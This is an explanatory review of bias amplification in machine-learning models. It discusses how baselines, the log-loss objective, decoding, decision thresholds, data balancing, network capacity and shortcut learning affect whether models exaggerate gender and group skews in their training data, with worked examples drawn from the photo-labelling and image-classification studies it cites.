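# How model architecture, training objective and adaptation method amplify training-data biases in large pretrained models

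## What it means for a model to amplify the bias in its data

Bias amplification is the tendency of some machine-learning models to produce outputs that are more skewed than their training data. If seven in ten programmers in a collection of pictures are men, an image generator trained on the collection will probably draw mostly men when users ask for a programmer. The generator amplifies the bias if it draws men nine times in ten, because imitating the collection would produce only seven.

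Researchers have measured the effect since at least 2017, at first in systems that label photographs. Large pretrained models are a harder case because a developer trains one once, on a very broad body of text or images, and then fits it to many uses, so design choices at several points could change a skew. The architecture is the structure of the network, including its type, depth and width. The pretraining objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, which for most language models is the error in predicting the next word. Adaptation is anything the developer does afterwards to make the model useful, from further training on a narrower dataset (fine-tuning) to writing a prompt. Decoding is the rule that turns the model's probabilities into a word or picture.

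Take a body of text in which 70% of the programmers are men. This skew between a group and a role is a training-data bias, and the term implies nothing about whether 70% is the right figure. A model that learns from the text amplifies the bias if it makes more than 70% of its programmers men. At exactly 70% it reproduces the bias, and at 60% it dampens it. (Some authors also use "amplification" for a growing gap in accuracy between groups, which is a different thing.)

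### Three baselines

Whether an output counts as amplified depends on the baseline it is compared with. Studies use at least three baselines: the training data, an even split between groups, and real-world statistics. Suppose that 80% of working programmers are men (an invented figure) and that two models both learned from the 70% text.

| Baseline | Men in the baseline | Model A writes 75% men | Model B writes 65% men |
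|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 70% | 5 points too many | 5 points too few |
| Even split | 50% | 25 points too many | 15 points too many |
| Workforce | 80% | 5 points too few | 15 points too few |

Model A amplifies the bias in its data, which brings its output closer to the actual workforce than the data was. Model B reduces the bias in its data, but a critic could still call it biased relative to either of the other two baselines. Only the training-data row separates the model's effect from the bias already in the data.

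Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, define overamplification as a mismatch between the distribution of a model's predictions and the distribution in its training data. They keep this separate from the "ideal distribution", which depends on the application and which people may not agree on. For instance, many people would not want a model to copy the present share of women in computer science. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as the share of an attribute minus its share in an ideal reference. Subtracting the data's bias from the bias of the generated images cancels the reference and leaves the shift from training to generation, so researchers can measure amplification without agreeing on an ideal. An even split is still useful for defining which direction counts as "more" biased. Zhao, Wang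 and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, the photo-labelling study behind much of the later work, treat an activity as leaning towards a gender when that gender's share exceeds one half, and then test whether that gender's share of the model's predictions is larger still.

Findings that sound like amplification often compare a model with something other than its training data. Nemani, Joel and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, describe a test of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which 83% of 388 occupations were more likely to go with a male identity than a female one. This result compares GPT-3 with an even split. Without the corresponding rates in its training text, we can't tell whether GPT-3 amplified, copied or dampened the bias there. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* suggests that language models amplify a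 bias in judging competence from faces, because the effect was larger in GPT-4o and other models than in human participants. The baseline in that comparison is people in an experiment, not the text the models learned from.

Amplification should be measured by comparing a model's bias with the bias in its training data, as a small experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* does. Fifty participants each judged whether 100 arrays of faces looked on average more happy or more sad. They leaned slightly towards "sad", choosing it 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers labelled 65% of new arrays as sad, about twelve points more than in its training labels, although only half were sad. When the researchers trained the same network on the correct labels, it reached 96% accuracy and showed no such bias.

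### Why an ideal learner would copy the skew

That result is puzzling because the usual training objective does not reward exaggerating the bias in the data. Most language models learn by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next.

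Suppose the text contains many sentences in which a pronoun refers back to a programmer, with no other clue to gender, and 70% of them have "he" and 30% "she". If the model gives "he" the probability *q*, and "she" the rest, its average loss is

L(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which equals zero only at *q* = 0.7, so an ideal learner would copy the skew exactly. The loss there is about 0.611. At *q* = 0.9 it is about 0.765, worse than the 0.693 a model would get by ignoring the data and giving each pronoun a probability of one half. Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss on each "he" sentence from 0.357 to 0.105 but raises the loss on each "she" sentence from 1.204 to 2.303. The increase outweighs the decrease even though only three sentences in ten use "she".

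Several papers start from the expectation that a model will reproduce the bias in its data without adding to it. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) point out that a photo-labelling model fitted by maximum likelihood (equivalent to minimising log loss) should be as skewed as its training set and no more. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) likewise assumes that diffusion models, which underlie many image generators, should replicate the biases in their data because training fits them to its distribution. Hovy and Prabhumoye, in a survey of bias in language processing, observe that next-word prediction "represents the world as we find it".

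The arithmetic above contradicts the common explanation of amplification, which is that models exaggerate imbalances in order to reduce training loss. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) give this explanation in *In Transformer We Trust*, a review of the failures of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. In their example, programmers are male 70% of the time in the data, and the model raises that share to nearly 90%. This increases the model's loss on those sentences by a quarter.

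Mondal and Jagtap credit the idea to Nemani and colleagues, who make the looser and more defensible claim that training objectives reward accurate prediction and so encourage a model to exploit spurious correlations, including ones with gender. Hovy and Prabhumoye made nearly the same argument earlier, and Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, also list loss functions among the things that can magnify bias.

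The looser version is partly right, because accuracy and log loss reward different behaviour. If only accuracy counts, the best policy is to answer "he" every time, which is right in 70% of cases. Answering "he" at random 70% of the time would be right in only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier optimised only for accuracy, on a simple task with unbalanced labels, learns always to give the majority label, but next-word pretraining minimises log loss instead.

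Spurious correlations alone do not explain amplification either. If some turn of phrase is more common with male programmers, a model might give "he" a probability of 80% in the four-fifths of training sentences that contain the phrase and 30% in the rest. The average is still 70%. A model that is free to adjust its overall rate for programmers has to match the true share on the training sentences. If its average prediction were higher, lowering all its predictions slightly would reduce the loss. Such a shortcut affects which programmers the model predicts to be men, but not their total share, as long as the inputs stay the same.

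### What could break the ideal

The argument assumes four conditions that real models do not fully meet: the learner has enough capacity, training reaches the minimum of the loss, the test inputs resemble the training inputs, and the model is judged by its probabilities.

A model with limited capacity has to share estimates across groups. Suppose programmers are 70% male in the data, roofers are 90% male, and the two occupations are equally common. If the model can store only one number for both, the number that minimises the loss is 80%, which amplifies the skew for programmers and reduces it for roofers.

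Incomplete training can have a similar effect. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that a language model's predictions first track the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. A model whose training stopped early might therefore write "he" after "programmer" at a rate closer to that for the text as a whole, which could be above or below 70%. Training for too long can instead make a network overfit, meaning that it fits the accidents of its training examples. It then tends to give new cases probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting when their model's probabilities were unexpectedly 3.2 percentage points more skewed on average than the training set, but they left the cause open.

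A model that has learned its training data perfectly can still appear to amplify bias if the test prompts resemble only part of that data. Suppose half the mentions of programmers come from biographies, where 60% are men, and half from news stories, where 80% are men, so that 70% are men overall. If every test prompt reads like a news story, a perfect model will describe 80% of programmers as men, and a researcher who compares that with the overall figure will report ten percentage points of amplification. The definition therefore has to refer to the comparable part of the training data, which in this example is the news stories.

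Decoding may be the simplest way to get from 70% to 90%. If nothing in the prompt indicates gender, a program that always outputs the most likely word turns a 70% probability of "he" into "he" every time. The same rule does little harm when the input makes gender clear. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, average amplification was 9.7 points in the model's top predictions and 3.2 points in the underlying probabilities. Text generators often use a milder rule, sampling at a "temperature" below 1, which sharpens the probabilities before drawing a word. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, or 84% and 16%. A temperature of about 0.39 produces the 90% in Mondal and Jagtap's illustration, even from a model that has copied its data exactly. For image generators, *How I Met Your Bias* treats the bias of a trained diffusion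 model as adjustable through the choice of sampling method, without further training.

The argument's premise no longer holds after later training. Once a developer fine-tunes the model on other data, reproducing the 70% in the original text no longer minimises the loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's choices between answers, rather than to match a distribution of text. Biderman and colleagues expect that RLHF can either reduce bias or introduce new bias from the people making those choices.

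Sharper decoding is the only one of these departures with a predictable direction, and only for a fixed prompt, where it always shifts outputs towards the majority. The others can enlarge or shrink a skew, so finding one in a model does not by itself explain an amplified output.

### The claim about foundation models

In 2021 a large group of researchers at Stanford University surveyed foundation models, their name for pretrained models that serve as the base for many applications. They wrote that existing work shows these models amplifying the biases in their training data, continuing a trend from earlier machine learning, but that it remained largely unclear which properties of the models were responsible, and how.

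The four studies they cited at that point all concern earlier kinds of model. Zhao and colleagues used conditional random fields, which score combinations of labels jointly, on top of features from the image networks VGG and ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues used the same kind of model on VGG features. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers and found amplification even after balancing the genders in the data. The image networks in at least two of these studies had been pretrained on a small scale on other photographs, but the researchers compared the outputs with the dataset for the task, not with the pretraining data.

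The fourth study, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), examines a different problem, a gap in error between groups that grows through a loop running outside the model. The developer of a service keeps retraining it on its remaining users. A group that gets worse predictions leaves at a higher rate, contributes less data, and then gets even worse predictions. In one simulation, two groups start with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and after 500 rounds one group has almost vanished from the data.

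The citations thus support the earlier trend but provide no direct evidence for the statement about foundation models. *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) had already reported that a transformer trained on dialogue amplified gender bias in the text it generated. That finding is closer evidence because it concerns the relevant architecture.

Five years on, Biderman and colleagues still find no studies that quantitatively connect imbalance in the data to bias in the model across the whole pipeline. They give the example of a developer who wants an image generator to draw women in each profession at the rate that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics records. Setting the share of women in the training pictures equal to that rate is not enough, and according to Biderman and colleagues no current training method produces the desired result. They add that each stage of training a language model could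 amplify, preserve or dampen the bias it receives, and by different mechanisms.

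## Activity recognition in photographs

Zhao and colleagues could measure amplification directly because every training picture had labels that they could count. They used two collections of web photographs, imSitu and COCO. Each imSitu picture has labels for an activity, such as cooking, and for whoever or whatever fills each role in it, including the "agent", the person doing the activity. They dropped activities that don't centre on people, such as wagging, which left 212 activities and roughly 60,000 pictures. COCO has labels for objects but not for gender, so they took gender from the five captions that come with each picture, looking for the words "man" and "woman" and discarding pictures whose captions mentioned both. They kept 66 kinds of object that often appear with people.

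Their model predicts gender together with the activity or objects. For imSitu, the conditional random field gives one score to each possible activity and another to each pairing of an activity with a role-filler, such as cooking with a female agent. It outputs the combination with the highest total score. The pairing scores let the model learn that "cooking" and "woman" often occur together, and this association can determine the prediction when the picture is unclear.

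Women made up 67% of the cooks in the imSitu training set. When the trained model labelled new pictures, women made up 84% of the cooks. (The paper's abstract describes the same change as a disparity growing from 33% to 68%, which are the gaps between the women's share and the men's.)

Cooking was an extreme case. The majority gender's share rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points across all activities in the imSitu development set, and by 3.6 points across COCO objects. Only 46% of the imSitu activities showed any amplification, so the average reflects large increases in some of them. The average increase was 7.2 points for activities that were already at least 70% one gender. Some activities with a mild skew also shifted substantially. For example, men were 40% of the people serving in the training set and 12% in the predictions.

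The researchers then reduced the effect without retraining the model. They required men's share of each activity, counted over the whole test set, to stay within five points of the training share. Because the rule applied to the whole set, they labelled all the pictures, checked the shares, penalised the pairings that came up too often, and repeated this for up to 100 rounds. On the test sets, average amplification fell from 4.2 points to 2.5 for imSitu and from 4.0 to 2.1 for COCO. Accuracy barely changed (from 24.14% to 24.01% on imSitu). In the cooking example, men's share rose only from 16% to 20%, still far below the 33% in the training data.

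### Choosing the likeliest label

If adjusting the final decisions removes almost half the amplification, at least some of it probably arises when the model turns its scores into labels. The simplest mechanism, already described for pronouns, requires no error in learning. Suppose 70% of cooks are women and a hundred pictures show only a pair of hands and a pan. A perfectly trained model would give each picture a 70% probability of showing a woman, but if it chose the most likely label each time, it would label all 100 cooks as women.

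Most real pictures give some clue to gender, which weakens the effect. If the model could identify gender perfectly in some cooking pictures and not at all in the rest, the second group would have to make up about half of the pictures for this mechanism alone to raise 67% to 84%.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, analyze the case where every picture gives partial evidence. They assume the evidence follows a bell curve for each group and the classifier is the most accurate one possible. The predicted share of women then depends only on the majority's share and the distance between the two curves. With 70% women, their formula gives 73% women among the predicted labels if the averages for women and men are two standard deviations apart, 83% if they are one apart, and 96% if they are half a standard deviation apart. The weaker the evidence, the more often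 the classifier predicts the majority group. Because this classifier is already as accurate as possible, any correction must reduce accuracy, though only slightly if there are enough borderline cases to relabel.

The same effect occurs outside photography. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines a commercial US voter file that labels each person with their most likely race or ethnicity, based on details such as name and location. In North Carolina, where many voters state their own race, the share of voters labelled African-American was 28.2% too low. Badly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of that shortfall, and choosing the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9. Compared with the file's own probabilities, the labels undercounted voters of colour in 48 of 50 states. They overcounted Asian voters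 in Hawaii and African-American voters in Washington, DC, because choosing the most likely label favours the largest local group.

Drawing each label at random according to its probability would restore the right totals but cause more individual mistakes. Dong and colleagues instead choose all the labels jointly, much as Zhao and colleagues did with their constraints. If two people each have a 50% chance of being in either of two groups, the joint method can put one in each group. In the voter file, this removed the bias that came from choosing labels, with almost no loss of accuracy.

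In the original COCO predictions, Wang and Russakovsky's *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) found that the model predicted a man in 75.6% of the pictures, though only 71.2% contained one. When they adjusted the threshold for "man" so that the predicted total matched the real one, average amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1, compared with 2.1 under the constraints. Some objects may still have shown amplification, since decreases for others can offset it in the average. Still, much of the amplification that the 2017 measure detected in COCO came from the model's threshold for choosing between "man" and "woman". Threshold changes also nearly eliminated measured amplification in the face classifiers tested in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023).

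### What remains in the probabilities

To test whether the decision rule explains all of the amplification, Jia and colleagues measured bias without it. They used imSitu and a model of the same kind, but added up the model's probabilities instead of counting its top predictions. If the model gave a picture a 60% chance of showing a woman cooking and a 20% chance of showing a man cooking, the picture counted as 0.6 of a female cook and 0.2 of a male one. If the model had matched its training distribution, as minimising log loss should make it do, these totals would have given the same shares of women and men as the training data.

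The probabilities came close to the training shares but did not match them. They differed by more than five percentage points for 109 activities, compared with 173 for the top predictions.

The researchers then corrected the probabilities themselves. Among all distributions that kept each activity close to its training share, they looked for the one nearest to the model's own. This took average amplification in the probabilities from the 3.2 points mentioned earlier to −0.5. Amplification in the top predictions fell only from 9.7 points to 6.7. Most of the amplification in the labels therefore persisted when the probabilities had the right totals, which is what the argument about hands and pans would predict. (The starting figure of 9.7 is about twice what Zhao and colleagues had found on the same task, and the paper does not explain why.)

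The decision rule cannot explain the 3.2 points in the probabilities. Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting but did not test this, for example by comparing models that overfit to different degrees.

### Balancing the data

Wang and colleagues tested whether removing a skew from the training data is enough to stop models from exaggerating it. They trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise objects or activities without predicting gender, and discarded pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

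The 2017 measure cannot be used here because it requires gender predictions and an initial gender majority, so Wang and colleagues measured "leakage" instead. They trained a second network, the attacker, to predict the gender of the person in a picture from the true labels alone. They tested it on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. Then they trained another attacker on the model's outputs. If gender can be predicted more accurately from the outputs than from the true labels, the model has strengthened the link between gender and the task.

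Models also make mistakes, and random mistakes hide information about gender. For a fair comparison, the researchers added random errors to the true labels until those labels were as inaccurate as the model's predictions.

| Training data | Attacker's accuracy from true labels with added errors | Attacker's accuracy from model outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
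| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, but the difference between labels and outputs stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues think this happened because a dataset can be balanced only on what its annotators labelled. Suppose children often appear in cooking pictures, and more often with women than with men, but nobody has labelled the children. A network may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking, which would make it predict cooking more often for women even if its training set had equal numbers of male and female cooks. In support of this, the outputs of a COCO model still revealed 5.3 points more about gender than expected when the researchers blacked out a box around each person.

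The size of the effect is less certain. The attackers on the model's side are given its raw scores, which are continuous numbers, while those on the data's side are given yes-or-no labels. Raw scores can carry more information, so some of the gap may come from this difference in format. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, applied the leakage measure to a balanced COCO subset with the same number of pictures and got only 0.0006 for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, on a scale where ten points would be 0.10. Their experiment covered just 12 objects and used a different attacker and network, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does show that the measure depends a great deal on the set-up.

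Leakage also differs from a skewed share. When Wang and colleagues applied the 2017 constraints to a COCO model, leakage amplification rose from 12.9 points to 13.2, although the same method had halved amplification on the original measure. Leakage amplification fell to 4.8 points with training that made gender harder for an opposing model to predict from the network's internal features. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still uses the leakage measure, averaging five runs because the random errors make it noisy.

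### A measure with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky kept the idea of comparing shares but found two serious faults in the 2017 measure. First, it treats an activity as leaning towards whichever gender appears in more than half of its pictures, which goes wrong when one gender is more common in the whole dataset. Second, it uses only pairs of predictions. If a model predicts too many women cooking, the measure doesn't show whether the model wrongly predicted that women were cooking or that male cooks were women.

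Their replacement has two versions. For a group *a* (such as women) and a task *t* (such as cooking), the change Δ is

- gender to task: Δ = P(model predicts *t* | true group is *a*) − P(*t* | *a*)
- task to gender: Δ = P(model predicts *a* | true task is *t*) − P(*a* | *t*).

Next comes a number *y*, which equals 1 if *a* and *t* occur together in the training data more often than they would by chance, meaning that P(*a*, *t*) > P(*a*)P(*t*). Otherwise *y* is 0. The score averages over all pairs of groups and tasks, reversing the sign of Δ where *y* is 0:

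BiasAmp = (1 / (number of groups × number of tasks)) × Σ [*y*Δ − (1 − *y*)Δ].

A positive score means the model has strengthened the associations in its data, including negative ones. If men in the data cook less often than expected by chance and the model predicts even fewer male cooks, that counts as amplification.

A small dataset adapted from the paper shows the difference. It has 90 pictures of men, 30 of them cooking, and 30 pictures of women, 20 of them cooking. Two thirds of the women are cooking, compared with one third of the men, so cooking is associated with women. But men are 30 of the 50 cooks, so the 2017 measure classifies cooking as a male activity. Suppose three models label pictures with exactly these proportions.

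| What the model gets wrong | 2017 measure | Gender to task | Task to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every woman and no man as cooking | −0.60 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Misses 10 of the 30 male cooks | −0.10 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Takes 5 of the 30 male cooks for women | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

For the top row, the gender-to-task change is 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 for women and 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 for men. Men cook less often than expected by chance, so the formula reverses the sign of their change, and the average is 1/3. All three models exaggerate the link between women and cooking, but the 2017 measure makes all three appear to reduce bias. It also gives the last two models the same score, although one has trouble recognising cooking and the other has trouble recognising men.

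Both faults affected the original COCO results. Ovens are associated with women in the data, because men are in only 56% of the pictures with ovens but 71% of all the pictures. The 2017 measure counted ovens as male because 56% is more than half, so when the model strengthened the association with women, the measure recorded a ten-point reduction in bias. Keyboards illustrate the other fault. Men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions, one of the increases Zhao and colleagues had singled out. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the directions, they found that the model detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men (in 0.20% of them, when the true figure was 0.32%). It also predicted men in 78% of the pictures that contained keyboards, when the true figure was 70%. The problem was in predicting gender, so improving the keyboard detector would not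 have fixed it. A developer who doesn't need gender predictions can remove this kind of amplification by not making them.

### What the directional measure misses

The directional measure cannot detect amplification in balanced data. When gender and task are not associated in the training set, neither direction of change counts as "more" biased, and in the task-to-gender version a rise for women cancels an equal fall for men. Tokas and colleagues trained a network on balanced COCO pictures and hid progressively more of each person. The network relied increasingly on the background to predict gender, including unlabelled skis and ski poles, but the directional score stayed at 0.0000.

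Their alternative combines the directional idea with attackers. It measures how well gender predicts the task, or the task predicts gender, first in the data and then in the model's output, and divides the difference by the sum. This score rose from 0.02 to 0.10 as they hid more of the person. A drawback is that it treats a dataset as unbiased only if every combination of group and outcome is equally common. If 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get a job, the directional measure shows no bias because the rates are equal, while theirs shows bias because the counts differ. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional measure for such cases.

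Averaging can also hide amplification. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) describes a model whose average amplification was about zero because one feature changed by +0.61 and another by −0.60. The paper also points out that measuring single labels misses combinations. In imSitu, unloading and being indoors are each associated with men, but unloading indoors is associated with women, because those pictures tend to show women with laundry or dishes. A model could exaggerate that combined association without changing either single-label score. Wang and Russakovsky suggest reporting every pair separately, which helps with cancellation but not with combinations.

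The measure also assumes that each case has a correct answer. Although *y* comes from the training data, the Δ terms compare predictions with the true labels of the test pictures, so a model that makes no mistakes always scores zero. This works for photographs of keyboards, but not for a sentence with a blank, where several words would be acceptable and someone has to choose the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky used a version of the language model BERT to fill in pronouns for people in various occupations. The same outputs scored +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against rough counts from Wikipedia (part of BERT's training text), and −0.125 against US employment figures.

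A gender-to-task score measures how errors vary with gender, but the arrows in the measure do not establish causes, and Wang and Russakovsky explicitly make no causal claim. One training run is also not enough to compare models. They trained three image networks (ResNet18, AlexNet and VGG16) five times each on photographs of celebrities, to predict whether a face was young or had a big nose. The networks ranked consistently on accuracy, but their ranges for bias amplification overlapped too much to tell which architecture amplified bias more. Changing the balance of groups in the training data produced differences larger than the noise.

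## Image classifiers with planted biases

The biases in imSitu and COCO depend on which photographs their collectors gathered, so a researcher cannot vary a bias and observe how a model responds. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by planting the bias themselves.

They mainly used Fashion MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, and CIFAR-100, which has colour photographs of a hundred kinds of object. They randomly assigned each kind to a positive or a negative class, so a network might have to label trousers, sandals and bags as positive and coats as negative. To create two groups, they inverted some of the pictures, swapping light and dark. The inverted and ordinary pictures correspond to the women and men in the photo-labelling studies.

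A parameter ε, between 0 and ½, sets the strength of the bias. The researchers inverted a fraction ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones. At ε = 0, inversion is unrelated to class. At ε = 0.2, they inverted 30% of the positive images and 70% of the negative ones. At ε = ½, they inverted all the negative images and none of the positive ones, so inversion alone identifies the class.

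They trained ResNets for 500 passes through the data and repeated the experiments with 20 random assignments of kinds to classes, so that the results would not depend on one unusual grouping. They scored the networks with the group-to-task version of Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure.

The measure becomes simple in this design. If half the pictures are positive and the test pictures have the same bias as the training pictures, then

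amplification = ½ × (share of ordinary pictures labelled positive − share of inverted pictures labelled positive) − ε.

At ε = 0.2, 70% of ordinary pictures and 30% of inverted ones are positive. A network that labels 80% of the ordinary pictures and 20% of the inverted ones positive scores ½ × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

The same score can be written in terms of mistakes. Call a picture typical if it fits the planted bias (ordinary and positive, or inverted and negative) and atypical if it goes against it. Then

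amplification = (½ − ε) × error rate on atypical pictures − (½ + ε) × error rate on typical pictures.

A network therefore amplifies the bias when it misclassifies more atypical pictures than typical ones, even though there are fewer atypical pictures.

### The strength of the planted bias

Hall and colleagues found no amplification at ε = 0, where there is no bias, and the most at intermediate to high levels of bias. By the formula, amplification should fade at both extremes, because inversion doesn't help predict the class when there is no bias, and no atypical pictures are left to misclassify when the bias is complete.

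The amplification in between need not come from a fault in training. Suppose a classifier can always tell whether a picture is inverted but has only partial evidence about its class, which follows the two bell curves that Leino and colleagues assumed for photographs. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, their formula gives the following amplification, in percentage points.

| ε | Ordinary pictures that are positive | Clearer evidence (curves two standard deviations apart) | Weaker evidence (one standard deviation apart) |
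|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 3.1 | 12.8 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 4.0 | 13.9 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even this ideal classifier amplifies most at intermediate to high bias. Its score depends only on the data, so the experiments that vary the network or its training are more informative.

### Capacity, data and training time

As the researchers made their ResNets deeper, amplification first fell and then rose. They found the same pattern when they widened the networks and when they varied weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training and so limits how closely the network can fit the data.

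Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, while amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times as strong. A developer who tunes weight decay only for accuracy would therefore choose a value too weak to minimise amplification. In a talk on the study, Hall suggested that developers could tune such settings to reduce amplification.

More training data generally reduced amplification, but networks trained on very little data also showed less of it. This may be because these networks make many mistakes on typical pictures too, which lowers the amplification calculated by the formula.

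Amplification also changed greatly during training and was strongest early. Two networks with the same design and training data could therefore get quite different amplification scores if one stopped training sooner.

### The easier signal first

Hall and colleagues propose that these patterns arise because a network first uses whichever signal is easier to detect. The background of a Fashion MNIST picture is normally black, so almost any corner shows whether the picture is inverted. Recognising the class is much harder, because the network has to distinguish ten kinds of item and learn which ones count as positive.

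At ε = 0.2, a network that has learned only to detect inversion can be right 70% of the time by labelling every ordinary picture positive and every inverted one negative. Its amplification is then 30 points, the maximum possible at that level of bias. As the network learns to recognise the clothes, it relies less on inversion and amplification falls. A network that is too small never learns to recognise the clothes well, which would explain the falling side of the V.

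Like the classifier that saw only hands and a pan, such a network need not have exaggerated anything in its probabilities. On this reading, the easy signal explains why the network is still unsure about the class, and choosing the most likely label turns that uncertainty into a skew.

Hall and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they swapped the roles of class and group, so that the network classified pictures as inverted or not, and the kind of object served as the group. The planted bias was as strong as before, but the amplification mostly disappeared. Atypical pictures were just as rare after the swap, so their rarity alone cannot have caused the original effect.

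The swap is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than it looks, because networks detect inversion so easily that they make hardly any mistakes, and that alone keeps their scores near zero.

The second test changed the difficulty gradually by blending pairs of photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten kinds of object. The first photograph determined the class and the second determined the group, so a picture might be an airplane with a faint bird laid over it. The weight of the second photograph ranged from 0 to 1. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. But making the bird clearer also made the airplane fainter, so the test cannot separate the effect of an easy group from that of a hard class.

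Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a signal predicts the label from how easy it is to extract. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures containing a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label with 90% accuracy. As the circle grew relative to the square, the network relied on the circle more than a statistically optimal classifier would. At a size ratio of four, it favoured the circle even when the square was the better predictor.

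They found a similar preference in photographs of birds, where the background was an unreliable clue to the type of bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds shown against backgrounds unusual for their type. Although these experiments measure reliance on a signal rather than a shift in group shares, they support the first step of Hall and colleagues' explanation better than the original tests do. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion for medical and other images, finding that misleading signals harmed a network only when they were easier to learn than the signals that defined the task.

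In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. A true rule determined the label, and a simpler, misleading rule, applied to other positions, usually agreed with it. For one family of rules, the network learned both at the same time rather than the simpler one first. The network learned the true rule more slowly when the misleading rule was simpler or agreed with it more often. With unlimited fresh data, though, it eventually learned the true rule fully, even when the two rules agreed 99% of the time.

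The network also kept the simpler rule in its internal features after the rule was no longer necessary. A network with a low amplification score at the end of training may therefore have stopped using the group signal but still encode it, so later training could use it.

Rarity probably matters too, although the swap shows that it is not enough alone. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) treat the training loss as the sum of a majority loss and a much smaller minority loss. Each training step follows the gradient of this sum, which for most possible weights points in nearly the same direction as the majority gradient. When they cut one CIFAR-10 class to 1% of its usual size, a ResNet-18 misclassified almost all images of that class for about 60 passes through the data. This mechanism would also make amplification strongest early in training, since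 atypical images are by definition the minority within each group.

### Large networks and overconfidence

An easy group signal does not explain the rising side of the V, because a larger network should be better at recognising the class and so should rely less on the group. Hall and colleagues suspect that large networks amplify bias because they are overconfident, meaning that they give their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Amplification was correlated with overconfidence in their experiments, but this does not show that one causes the other. The abstract of a later workshop version, *Bias Amplification in Image Classification*, still lists accuracy, capacity and amount of training data as correlates of amplification but no longer mentions overconfidence.

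Overconfidence alone cannot change this kind of score, because a picture whose probability rises from 70% to 90% keeps the same label. The score changes only if some pictures cross the 50% line, so whatever raises amplification in large networks must do more than inflate their confidence. Overfitting could raise it by making a network memorise its atypical training pictures individually instead of learning what they share with the rest of their class.

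The premise that large networks are overconfident is also out of date. It comes from tests of image networks published in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the best newer models were well calibrated compared with past ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that three more recent networks were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For one of them, ConvNeXt, dividing all the network's scores by the same constant cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.016. This correction doesn't change the predicted labels, so it would leave label-based amplification unchanged.

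Other evidence on size is mixed. Most of it concerns worst-group error, the error rate for the combination of group and class a model handles worst. This is relevant because errors on atypical pictures raise the amplification score.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) provides evidence that bias can increase with model size. Widening a ResNet trained on photographs of celebrities raised its worst-group error from 25.6% to over 60%, although average error fell. However, Pham, Chan and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) that those networks were trained with extra weight on the rare groups. Pham and colleagues used ordinary training, as Hall and colleagues did, and varied the depth and width of ResNets, other image networks and the language model BERT. They found that larger models never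 had clearly higher worst-group error.

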